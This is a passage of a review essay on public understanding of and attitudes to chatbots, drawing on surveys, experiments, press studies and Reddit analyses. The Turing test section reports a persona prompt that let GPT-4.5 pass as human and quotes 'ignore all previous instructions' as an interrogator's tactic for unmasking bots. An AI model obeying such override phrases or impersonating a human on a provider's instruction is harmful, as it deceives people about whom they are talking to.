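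Using chatbots does not seem to correct the main error. Frequent users did better on the question about learning, but only 27% of regular users knew how a chatbot produces a reply, and 44% chose the database. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a newer survey of 5,154 adults from July 2026, found a similar pattern with different questions. In it, 59% of respondents said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and got 48% right on average. Daily users got 49% right, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

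Katherine Ognyanova, one of the Rutgers researchers, said that use appears to raise confidence much faster than knowledge. The survey can't establish that use came first, because people who already felt confident may have taken up the tools sooner. But both surveys suggest that people can use a chatbot every day and learn very little about how it works.

Seymour and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Microsoft's Copilot and found that they had picked up their methods of using it by trial and error, from friends and from social media. None mentioned using guidance from the company. One had repeatedly searched online for prompts and learned there to tell a chatbot to assume it was an expert. Chatbots usually pick words partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers a minute apart. But many participants believed that a question would get the same answer at a later date, as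 long as Copilot's sources had not changed.

### Knowing that it can be wrong

People in the industry say a model "hallucinates" when it produces false or invented information. In the Searchlight poll, 51% of people picked the right meaning of the term, 21% thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant the system was overwhelmed by too many questions. Mishra concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up.

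That conclusion goes too far, because the question tested whether people knew a piece of jargon. Two months later, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 US adults about the same issue in plain words. About 74% agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong, and only 5% disagreed. Only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is hallucinating. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown, which may have inflated the 74%, but 68% also rejected the statement that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up. Most Americans evidently know that chatbots make mistakes, and 53% said they had seen a wrong answer that sounded real.

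They are less sure what causes the mistakes. Only about half rejected the idea that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and 18% accepted it. A clear prompt helps a chatbot address the right question, but it does not ensure that the answer is true. The 18% would presumably blame their own wording for a false answer, as Seymour's participants did when Copilot failed them.

About 26% of people in the same survey thought that generative AI can distinguish what is true from what is false, which it can't do reliably. More people, 41.5%, agreed that these systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and a third disagreed. Chatbots do respond to instructions, but their developers don't write or foresee the individual replies. Microsoft didn't tell its Bing chatbot to declare its love to a journalist, for example. In the same survey, 65% said that generative AI systems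 should bear responsibility for the consequences of their decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the systems only do what they are told, unless many respondents meant that the companies should be responsible.

### Half-truths that experts share

Informed people also misunderstand chatbots, usually by treating one true fact as a complete explanation. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes six such errors among researchers, policymakers and the public.

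| Common idea | What is right about it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is just autocomplete | The first stage of training is word prediction | The finished product has had more training and may also search, run code or use other software |
| It gives the average of the internet | It learns from a vast amount of text | It learns a wide range of possible continuations, so a bland style comes largely from the provider's settings and the user's prompt |
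| It only repeats text it has memorised | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Models also recombine what they have learned, so an answer is not necessarily a copy |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The model itself does not change during a chat | The product may store notes and conversations separately, and the provider may train later models on them |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral model | Many products do have separate filters | The training alters the same internal numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills |
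| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | It does many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is no proof of beliefs or desires, and the lack of a human-like mind does not make the skill an illusion |

The first row complicates the Searchlight result. The answer the poll counted as correct, guessing the next words, accurately describes each step, but someone who relies on it alone may badly underestimate what the whole system can do. Lin worries that both errors, dismissing these systems and treating them as minds, lead institutions to make poor rules. He cites publishers' policies stating that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". In his view, this turns a disputed claim about the nature of thought into a rule for authors, when the useful question is how reliable a given system is at a given task.

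Lin's article argues from examples, so it can't show how common each misconception is. It does explain why a survey with one right answer per question may miss much of what people understand. A person who chooses "database" may be thinking of a chatbot's web search, and one who chooses "guessing words" may just have learned a slogan.

Such questions also miss some practical understanding. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025), 20 people used ChatGPT 3.5 and received meaningless replies to their requests. Participants who had a background in computer science or had used language models consistently took the nonsense for an error. Novices thought the machine was producing it of its own accord. The nonsense also abruptly changed how participants saw ChatGPT, from a polite and soothing presence to something alien, or to a human-like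 being that might be hostile to humanity.

This is consistent with the finding that regular users know no more than others about how chatbots work, because the two studies measured different things. A person can learn from experience what a malfunction looks like without learning what causes it. But Rapp and colleagues studied a small group that included people with technical training, and today's chatbots rarely produce gibberish. Users now mostly face answers that are coherent but wrong, and the study doesn't show whether experience helps with those.

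### Whether people think it has a mind

The novices' reaction raises the possibility that talking to chatbots has persuaded many people that the machines are conscious, as it persuaded Blake Lemoine. The best before-and-after evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, questioned 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and 1,169 in 2023. "Sentient" here means capable of feelings, such as pleasure and pain.

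*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports that people's ratings of AI's mental abilities and their moral concern for some specific types of AI rose slightly between its 2021 and 2023 surveys. The share who believed that sentient AI already exists, about 19%, did not change significantly. Answers to more general moral questions did not change significantly either. For example, 75% agreed in 2021 that sentient AI would deserve respect, and 71% agreed in 2023. People also thought language models had less of a mind than AI in general.

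The institute repeated the survey in late 2024 with 1,099 people. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of them said sentient robots or AIs exist, 45% said they don't, and 38% were not sure. The share who said they exist had not risen sharply after two years of ChatGPT.

That does not rule out an effect on the people who use chatbots most. Only 29% of the 2024 sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, so heavy users could easily have changed their minds without moving the average much. The question also covers every kind of robot and AI, so someone who pictured a humanoid robot in 2021 may have pictured ChatGPT in 2024.

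A much larger figure, 67%, is often quoted. It comes from a 2023 survey, published in 2024, in which the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to what extent ChatGPT was capable of having experiences. The 67% includes everyone who chose any point on the scale above the lowest, "clearly not". People who used ChatGPT more often tended to rate it higher.

The gap between 67% and 17% comes mostly from the form of the question. On a hundred-point scale, a person who thinks a chatbot is very unlikely to be conscious, but won't rule it out, counts among the 67%. In the 2024 AIMS survey, the same person would probably have answered "no" or "not sure". Adding the "yes" and "not sure" answers brings the AIMS figure to 55%, which is not far from Colombatto and Fleming's. Both results fit a public in which firm believers are a minority and many people are undecided. The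 link with frequent use may mean only that people who find ChatGPT lifelike enjoy using it more.

Results also depend on how participants are recruited. Colombatto and Fleming recruited theirs through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Pauketat and colleagues gave their 2024 survey to a second sample of 1,510 people from Prolific, using its "representative" option, and the answers differed significantly from the first sample's on 82% of the items. The Prolific group knew AI better (64% had talked with a robot or AI) and was more sceptical (11% said that sentient AI exists and 64% said that it doesn't). Age, politics, income and experience with AI explained little of the difference in most attitudes, so researchers can't remove it simply by adjusting for those factors. Many experiments on chatbots rely on Prolific, so their averages may not apply to the general public.

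### Warmer metaphors

People may respond to a machine as they would to a person and deny doing so, as Nass and Moon's participants did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, tried to get around this denial by collecting metaphors. In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked about 1,000 Americans on Prolific to complete the phrase "AI is like", and told them that accuracy didn't matter. They removed answers that looked ChatGPT-written, which left 11,790 answers.

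A language model then scored each metaphor for how human it made AI sound. In effect, it hid the word "AI" and calculated whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" sounds far more natural than "it is a teacher". A second program scored each metaphor for warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to words for those qualities.

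Over the period, AI's perceived human-likeness rose by 34% and its perceived warmth by 41%, while its perceived competence fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer or a search engine. Women, older people and people of colour were more likely to choose human-like metaphors. The metaphors people chose accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much they trusted AI.

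The collection began six months after ChatGPT's release, so it has no data from before then. Automatic scoring will misjudge some metaphors, but those errors would produce a steady rise only if they changed from month to month. The trend is probably real, at least among Prolific's users.

This finding doesn't contradict the flat trend in the AIMS survey. Someone can call AI a friend because it is patient and helpful, and still answer "no" when a survey asks whether it has feelings. ELIZA's users did much the same. But a survey of explicit beliefs can miss a change in how people feel about these systems. The shift away from "search engine" did not bring a better understanding of how chatbots work, since 45% of Americans still chose the database explanation in August 2025.

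### Changing what people see in a chatbot

Metaphors can shape beliefs as well as express them, and an experiment can separate the two. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans without special knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third as companions with intentions. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and ending, and the same basic account of how models learn from data. Everyone then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

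People who saw the companion video credited the models with more of these capacities than people in any other group, including those who had seen no video. A second experiment with 604 people nine months later found the same result. The machine and tool videos affected other attitudes, such as trust in the models' output, but not beliefs about the models' minds.

Participants gave their ratings right after the video, so some may have repeated what the narrator had told them, and the effect may not last. But it took less than five minutes to produce, and companies that sell AI companions can send a similar message every day.

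The machine video is more relevant to whether teaching people how chatbots work would help. Watching it did not make people see less of a mind in the models, but in the second experiment, those who had watched it were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. Explaining how chatbots work may therefore make users more careful with a chatbot's answers, even if it does not change what they think they are talking to. One experiment with short factual tasks is weak support for a public education programme, but the result is more encouraging than would be expected from the theory of automatic social responses.

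All these participants knew that the subject was a machine. People also meet unlabelled chatbots and have to judge from the conversation alone whether they are talking to a person. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of this judgment, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time and tries to pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* with 126 students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, who played 1,023 five-minute games.

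OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Interrogators choosing between it and a real person took it for the human 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 got 56% with the same instructions, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.5 dropped to 36% without the character. ELIZA got only 23%, so interrogators were not just guessing.

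Much of the success came from a description of a character, which any provider or fraudster could write in a few minutes. Jones and Bergen treat the test mainly as a measure of whether a program can take a person's place without anyone noticing, and leave open whether it measures intelligence. Their interrogators mostly made small talk, and explained their verdicts by citing writing style and the flow of the conversation far more often than knowledge or reasoning. The games typically lasted eight messages, and a longer exchange might have given the program away.

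Neither knowing about language models nor using chatbots often made a consistent difference to people's accuracy. An earlier paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), had found that people who knew more about the technology, or had played more of the experiment's games, were better at detecting AI. The best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of those games, against 66% for real people. Newer models may no longer show the signs that informed people used to look for, but the format had also changed, since interrogators in the earlier experiment judged one partner at a time. The most accurate interrogators in 2025 said something bizarre to see how the other side would react, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", tactics that few people would try on a stranger who seemed normal.

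## What surveys show about use, trust and worry

Americans have learned little about how chatbots work from using them, and that use has not made the country more hopeful about AI. Use and worry have risen together in the United States, but the pattern differs elsewhere.

### Use and outlook in the United States

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. The 2026 figure comes from the same February Pew survey that asked what people think of when they think of AI. Pew changed the question between the two years. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, while the 2026 figure counts people who say they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up belongs in the 2024 figure but perhaps not in the 2026 one, so the new wording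 probably hides some of the growth. Pew's figures for ChatGPT alone also rose before the wording changed, from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2025.

About a quarter of adults (24%) use a chatbot every day, including 4% who do so "almost constantly". The most common use is searching for information (42% of all adults), and 38% of employed people use chatbots for work. One in five adults asks for medical advice, and one in ten asks for emotional support or advice. Another use is companionship, reported by 4% of adults, which would be more than ten million people in a country the size of the United States.

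Of all adults, 30% said chatbots help their productivity, or about six in ten users, while 5% said chatbots hurt it. Few people reported an effect on their relationships, with 6% saying chatbots help and 7% saying they hurt.

Expectations for society are much gloomier. Among adults, 40% expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expect a positive one. Asked about the effect on themselves, 31% expect it to be negative and 23% positive. Nearly two-thirds think AI is advancing too quickly, and 71% think it will make their personal information less secure.

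In 2026, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. The overall figure for the government changed little because the parties moved in opposite directions. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and rose from 54% to 74% on the Democratic side. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so many people were probably judging the administration as much as its handling of AI.

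### Young adults

Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%). But adults under 30 are also the most pessimistic about AI, with 48% expecting it to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. They are also more likely than older adults to expect it to harm them personally.

Pew surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, according to the polling firm SSRS. Pew's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that young adults have become less excited about AI as their worry has grown.

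Jobs are an obvious reason for young adults to be gloomier about AI, but they make the same forecast as everyone else. In the June survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to leave fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, and the technology site TechSpot notes that this worry now appears at every age. The forecast matters more to people who will still be working then. Someone who is 25 today will be in mid-career, while someone who is 65 will probably have retired long before. That would explain why young adults are gloomier without being better or worse informed, but the published figures don't test this explanation.

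### A British survey and its sample

Attitudes look more positive in *Large Language Models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute, who surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Of those surveyed, 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both. The average answer was 56.7 on a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms).

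Each participant also rated how much they trusted six sources of information on two topics chosen at random from a list of six.

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

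On every topic, people trusted chatbots less than experts and online search, but more than newspapers, television and social media. They also trusted chatbots less than friends and family, except on climate change. A chatbot that searches the web may base its answer on newspaper articles, so some people apparently trust the summary more than the reporting behind it. But trusting chatbots "at least somewhat" doesn't require much confidence in them. People can do so while knowing that chatbots make mistakes, and most Americans do know this.

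Enock and Margetts asked weekly users what they do with chatbots. Practical tasks were by far the most common use, but 31% said they seek personal or emotional support at least occasionally, 25% have deep conversations and 14% role-play. Men were less likely than women to seek support and more likely to role-play. Only 12% of weekly users said that talking to a chatbot felt "not at all human-like".

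In Enock and Margetts's survey, 92.7% of the sample had used a chatbot, which seems too high for the UK as a whole. They cite an Ipsos study for the BBC, published two months later, in which the figure was 58%. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific and matched their sample to the UK population by age, gender and region, but everyone in it had signed up to a website to answer surveys, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Pew, by contrast, recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, so people can't volunteer to join.

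A larger sample from the same website would have produced much the same figure. With 2,002 people picked at random, chance would rarely move a percentage by more than about two points, and the gap here is almost 35. Some of the gap may come from wording, since Enock and Margetts told participants to count chatbots built into other websites and apps. But they also attribute their high figure to the panel, and Pauketat and colleagues found the same skew when they compared their two American samples.

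The survey probably overstates use, enthusiasm and trust, and understates worry, because its sample has too large a share of chatbot users. Weekly users scored almost 19 points higher on the harms-and-benefits scale than other people of the same age, gender, education and politics. They were also much more likely to be enthusiastic and to trust chatbots on every topic, and less likely to be worried.

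About 68% of the sample used chatbots weekly, compared with 35% in the Ipsos study. If the sample had contained 35% weekly users, and the differences between them and everyone else had stayed the same, the average score would have fallen from 56.7 to about 50, which is neutral. Enthusiasm would have dropped from 77% to about 66% and worry would have risen from 70% to about 76%, making worry the more common feeling. This rough correction assumes that weekly users on Prolific feel the same as weekly users elsewhere, which may not be true.

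The 31% who seek support is a share of weekly users, so oversampling them does not directly distort the figure, but it becomes misleading when applied to the whole country. Multiplying 31% by the sample's 68% suggests that 21% of UK adults occasionally use chatbots this way. Using Ipsos's 35% instead gives 11%, close to the one in ten Americans who told Pew that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

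### Young people and loneliness

Young people use chatbots for company more often than respondents to the adult surveys do. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes an online Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look something up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% reported at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have such a friendship.

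Young people in most countries rated the quality of their AI companionship as middling. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI friend called the relationship high quality, but only 12% of the Poles did. Daily use of AI for any purpose ranged from about 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain to almost 40% in Brazil.

In the Gallup survey, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, time with a chatbot may replace time with people, or something else may lead to both loneliness and AI friendship. For example, among 1,000 hypothetical teenagers, 200 have just moved to a new town. Half of these newcomers are lonely and 60% have an AI friend, compared with 15% and 25% of the other 800. Within each group, teenagers with an AI friend are just as likely to be lonely as those without. Yet overall, 90 of the 320 teenagers with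 AI friends are lonely (28%), compared with 130 of the 680 without (19%). A survey that didn't ask about moving would find that teenagers with AI friends are lonelier, even though the chatbots had no effect on their loneliness.

Researchers can adjust for a cause such as moving house if they ask about it, but they can't adjust for every possible cause, and some may matter more than anything young people do online. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study in which young people's wellbeing was more strongly linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. Surveying the same people again a year later would show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, but a third cause could still produce both, one after the other.

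Gallup's researchers said their findings could not settle the direction of causation. An experiment can give better evidence because it randomly assigns who uses the chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that two weeks without AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness, though the participants mostly used AI to get things done rather than for companionship.

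### Richer and poorer countries

Attitudes to AI in Britain and the United States are not typical of the rest of the world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports on a 2026 Gallup and Microsoft survey of adults in 37 countries. In 34 of them, more people had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also found high levels of worry in Western countries generally.

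Much of this optimism comes from people who have never used AI. They made up 57% of those surveyed, on average, according to ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes the other 43% as daily users, but they are probably people who have ever used it. In 25 countries, a majority of people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, explains that awareness and use vary so much between countries that a question which is clear and relevant in one may confuse people in another.

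People in several lower-income countries are especially hopeful about AI. In a global poll reported by GZERO Media (2026), Nigeria had the widest margin of people who expected AI to be good for society over people who did not, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Yet Microsoft estimates that only 15.4% of people aged 15 to 64 in developing countries used a generative AI tool in early 2026, against 27.5% in developed ones. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) attributes this growing gap to unequal access to electricity, internet connections and basic digital skills. People who lack these may see AI mainly as an opportunity they don't have yet, while office workers in rich countries may see it as a threat to their jobs.

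Pew's surveys found less positive attitudes. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) also covers 37 countries and finds concern especially widespread in high-income ones. In Pew's 2025 survey, concern exceeded excitement in every country except Israel and South Korea, according to the Economics Observatory. These results need not contradict Gallup's, because Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement about AI spreading through daily life, and a person can feel fairly positive about AI without being excited about more of it. The lists of countries also differ.

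Optimism in poorer countries may not last. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI reports that nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only 2 points.

### Using AI while distrusting it

The simplest explanation for heavy use alongside widespread worry is that people are judging two different things. A chatbot may save someone an hour on a report, while the word "AI" makes the same person think of layoffs and surveillance. Only 29% of Americans told Pew that chatbots are the first technology they think of when they think of AI. If this explanation is right, making chatbots more useful would do little to reduce the worry. People should also rate the effects on themselves better than the effects on society, and Pew found that they do.

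Many regular users are also worried, so national averages are not simply combining hopeful users with fearful non-users. Regular users are more hopeful than other people, both in Britain and in the Gallup survey. But by a rough estimate from Enock and Margetts's figures, about six in ten weekly users in their sample were worried. They also found that, among people who used chatbots equally regularly, younger ones were slightly more negative than older ones, so the pessimism of young adults cannot come only from non-users.

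In the British survey, the odds that a weekly user trusted a chatbot's information were between 3.3 and 4.5 times those for everyone else, depending on the topic. This counts against the idea that experience makes people wary because frequent users see more mistakes. It doesn't refute the idea, because people who were put off by mistakes may have stopped using chatbots regularly. Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that the biggest unanswered question in the company's data is whether use affects trust or trust affects use.

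If the distrust is aimed at governments and companies, worry should follow people's opinion of those institutions more closely than their experience with chatbots. The partisan reversal in the United States fits this well, as do some international figures. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, while the average was 54%. In Indonesia, where people are very optimistic about AI, the share was 76%. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Someone can find ChatGPT useful at work and still doubt that OpenAI or the government will handle the consequences well, so distrust of institutions is easy to combine with the split between personal and social effects. Together, these two explanations fit the surveys better than the others do.

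Some people may also use chatbots because they feel they have to, as Ghosh and colleagues argue. An employee whose coworkers all write faster with AI, or a student whose classmates do, may start using it reluctantly. If so, worry should be highest among people whose job or course leaves them little choice, and many of them should welcome limits that apply to everyone. To test this, pollsters would have to ask users whether they feel free to stop, as well as how often they use chatbots and how they feel about AI.

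## What press coverage, online forums and everyday language show

Pollsters learn only about the topics they ask about, and most began asking about chatbots after ChatGPT's release. News articles, forum posts and recorded conversations exist from before and after the release, and the people who produced them chose their own subjects.

### How the news changed

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, which were American, British and Indian. The articles were published in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 to 842, though the researchers found them through Google, which may favour recent ones.

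The analysis used frame semantics, a method that sorts language by the kind of situation it describes. A program labelled the situations in 49,120 sentences about AI, marking, for example, each warning, who gave it and what it was about. The share of articles with at least one reference to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Because there were also far more articles, the number with such a reference rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Warnings became three times as common relative to other kinds of situation.

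Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences that mentioned danger, half from before the release and half from after. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the earlier sentences, and in 64% and 67.5% of the later ones. Some of the later sentences concerned specific abuses, such as fraud, but the share that mentioned only a vague threat from AI also roughly doubled.

ChatGPT's release may not have caused all of this. In March 2023 a widely publicised open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, so journalists had more warnings to report. People posting online were more cheerful. In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) examined about three million tweets up to that month and found a generally positive mood, with illustrators a marked exception.

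Less expectedly, Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of sentences about AI that presented it as thinking or speaking fell from 3.2% to 2.3% after the release. Before the release, more than a fifth of these sentences repeated one cliché, about how AI "thinks" a celebrity will look in old age. Chatbots brought in phrases such as "AI said" instead. The number of sentences presenting AI this way still rose from 190 to 1,011, so a general news reader would have seen far more of them.

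*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) studied company websites, statements by technology leaders and *New York Times* articles, and argues that four themes together created the hype around chatbots. Companies presented language models as sources of knowledge, commentators dwelt on their eerie behaviour, the press portrayed competition between technology giants as a battle, and prominent figures predicted either catastrophe or salvation. On this account, even a warning about a frighteningly powerful chatbot helps to sell it. The study interprets texts, so it can't show how readers received them.

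A newer study suggests that some of the caution in the press has little to do with AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East between January 2022 and September 2024. It used two language models to state the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI. North American articles more often had morals about scepticism, risk and greed, and less often about progress and cooperation.

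The researchers then checked 4,000 articles from the same search that were not mainly about AI. In North America, 33% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But 41% of the other North American articles were negative too, so journalists there were, if anything, slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, North America's lead in cautionary lessons shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. The comparison with other news is more convincing than this adjustment, which may remove too much because an article can be negative precisely because its author is worried about AI.

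Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI in international surveys. The two press studies can't show whether newspapers contribute to this, because neither measured readers' opinions. A general distrust of institutions could produce both pessimistic articles and pessimistic survey answers.

### Professionals and the public on health

Chatbots look better in discussions of health. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, gathered 21,773 items about language models and health from December 2022 to December 2024. These were news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. On average, the tone was neutral in the news and positive in the other sources, and it became more positive over time.

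Professionals and the public discussed different uses. Journalists and research institutions concentrated on clinical work such as diagnosis, and press releases also covered drug discovery. On TikTok and Reddit, the most common subject was therapeutic support for mental health, which came up in 26.5% of TikTok videos and 30.7% of Reddit posts. Emotional companionship came next, at more than a fifth on each platform. People looking for advice on these uses would therefore find it mainly where contributors mentioned risks least. Contributors mentioned that chatbots might weaken human care and support in only 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts.

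When contributors of any kind mentioned a risk, it was usually wrong or misleading information, which appeared in 78.9% of news articles. They rarely explained why chatbots make such mistakes. About 31% of YouTube videos mentioned how a model generates text, but fewer than 3% of items on any other channel did, including 0.2% on TikTok. This may help explain why so many Americans think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

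Length partly explains the gap between professional and public accounts. The median news article had 898 words, while the median TikTok video had 228, which left less room for caveats. YouTube videos, with a median of 3,228 words, explained the most. A language model sorted the articles and videos, and it matched human judgements of risk only moderately well.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

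Reddit, a website of forums on particular subjects, has had one for ChatGPT since the day after its release. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts that 89,346 users made there up to the end of November 2025.

To find recurring features without choosing them in advance, the researchers used a program that converted each post into numbers representing its meaning. It found 128 features. A language model described each one in words, and the researchers removed those that were too general, too rare or outside their interest. A language model then labelled every post for the remaining 86 features. The researchers tracked how common each feature was from day to day and tested whether its trend changed at any of 12 major OpenAI releases.

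| Theme | Change in its share of posts |
|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | Rose from May 2024 |
| Attachment or companionship | Rose from May 2024 |
| AI consciousness | Rose from about the end of July 2024 |
| Naming ChatGPT; romantic relationships with AI | Rose over the whole period |
| Privacy; medical conditions; advanced features | Rose over the whole period |
| Basic questions, such as how to log in | Fell |
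| Programming and role-playing games | Fell |
| Predictions about AI, and how models represent knowledge | Fell |

Most of these changes suggest that ChatGPT had become ordinary. Among posts asking for help, the share that asked open questions about how to use it fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share that complained it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%.

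The emotional themes rose instead, and the turning point for therapy and attachment came with the release of GPT-4o, a new OpenAI model, on 13 May 2024. Dai and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4o caused the rise. Their method could place turning points only on the 12 release dates, so it would have assigned a change that began a few weeks earlier or later to the nearest one. OpenAI had also introduced memory across chats that April.

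Posts about seeking support and posts about feeling attached were largely separate. The researchers found 2,253 posts about therapy and 2,926 about companionship, but only 364 about both. Of the posts about companionship alone, 6.2% also discussed whether AI is conscious, compared with 0.8% of those about therapy alone. People who wrote about therapy were much more likely to mention privacy, and many of them seem to have treated ChatGPT as a useful but slightly risky service.

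Dai and colleagues also built a monitoring system that processes posts in date order and raises an alert when a theme grows. When run on the old data, it flagged the rise in posts about therapy as early as 29 October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the emotional effects of its product. But the researchers chose that theme knowing that it would matter, whereas someone watching in 2024 would have had to pick it out from dozens of others.

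### Reactions to new models

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied a wider set of 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. They used a language model to find the about 363,500 posts that named a particular company or model, and to identify the mood and themes of those posts. They then compared equal periods before and after each release.

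Overall, 38% of the posts were negative and 20% were positive. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative rose from about 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. For Anthropic, the negative share fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, so users were not simply becoming more negative about chatbots as a whole.

The largest change in any theme followed the release of GPT-4o, when the share of posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points. The researchers read a sample of these posts and found that people were mainly asking for features OpenAI had demonstrated but most users could not yet try, such as live voice conversation and the use of a camera, rather than expressing disappointment with the model itself. Emotional and human-like language about the model also rose sharply after this release, partly because of the voice. This agrees with the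 turning point that Dai and colleagues identified, although both teams used Reddit data and neither result covers people who don't post there.

### What enthusiasts cannot tell us

Reddit users are more likely than the public to be young, male, white and educated, and those who join a chatbot forum are probably also keener on technology. Removing the most active members would not correct this skew, since about half of each day's posts on the ChatGPT forum came from people posting there for the first time.

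People also post about what strikes them as new or upsetting. Posts about programming became rarer on the ChatGPT forum, but people may still have been using it to program. They may have come to take this use for granted or moved to a specialist forum. A drop in posts on one theme can make other themes appear to grow. If 10 out of 500 posts are about loneliness and half of the other posts disappear, the share about loneliness rises from 2% to almost 4%, even though the number of those posts hasn't changed.

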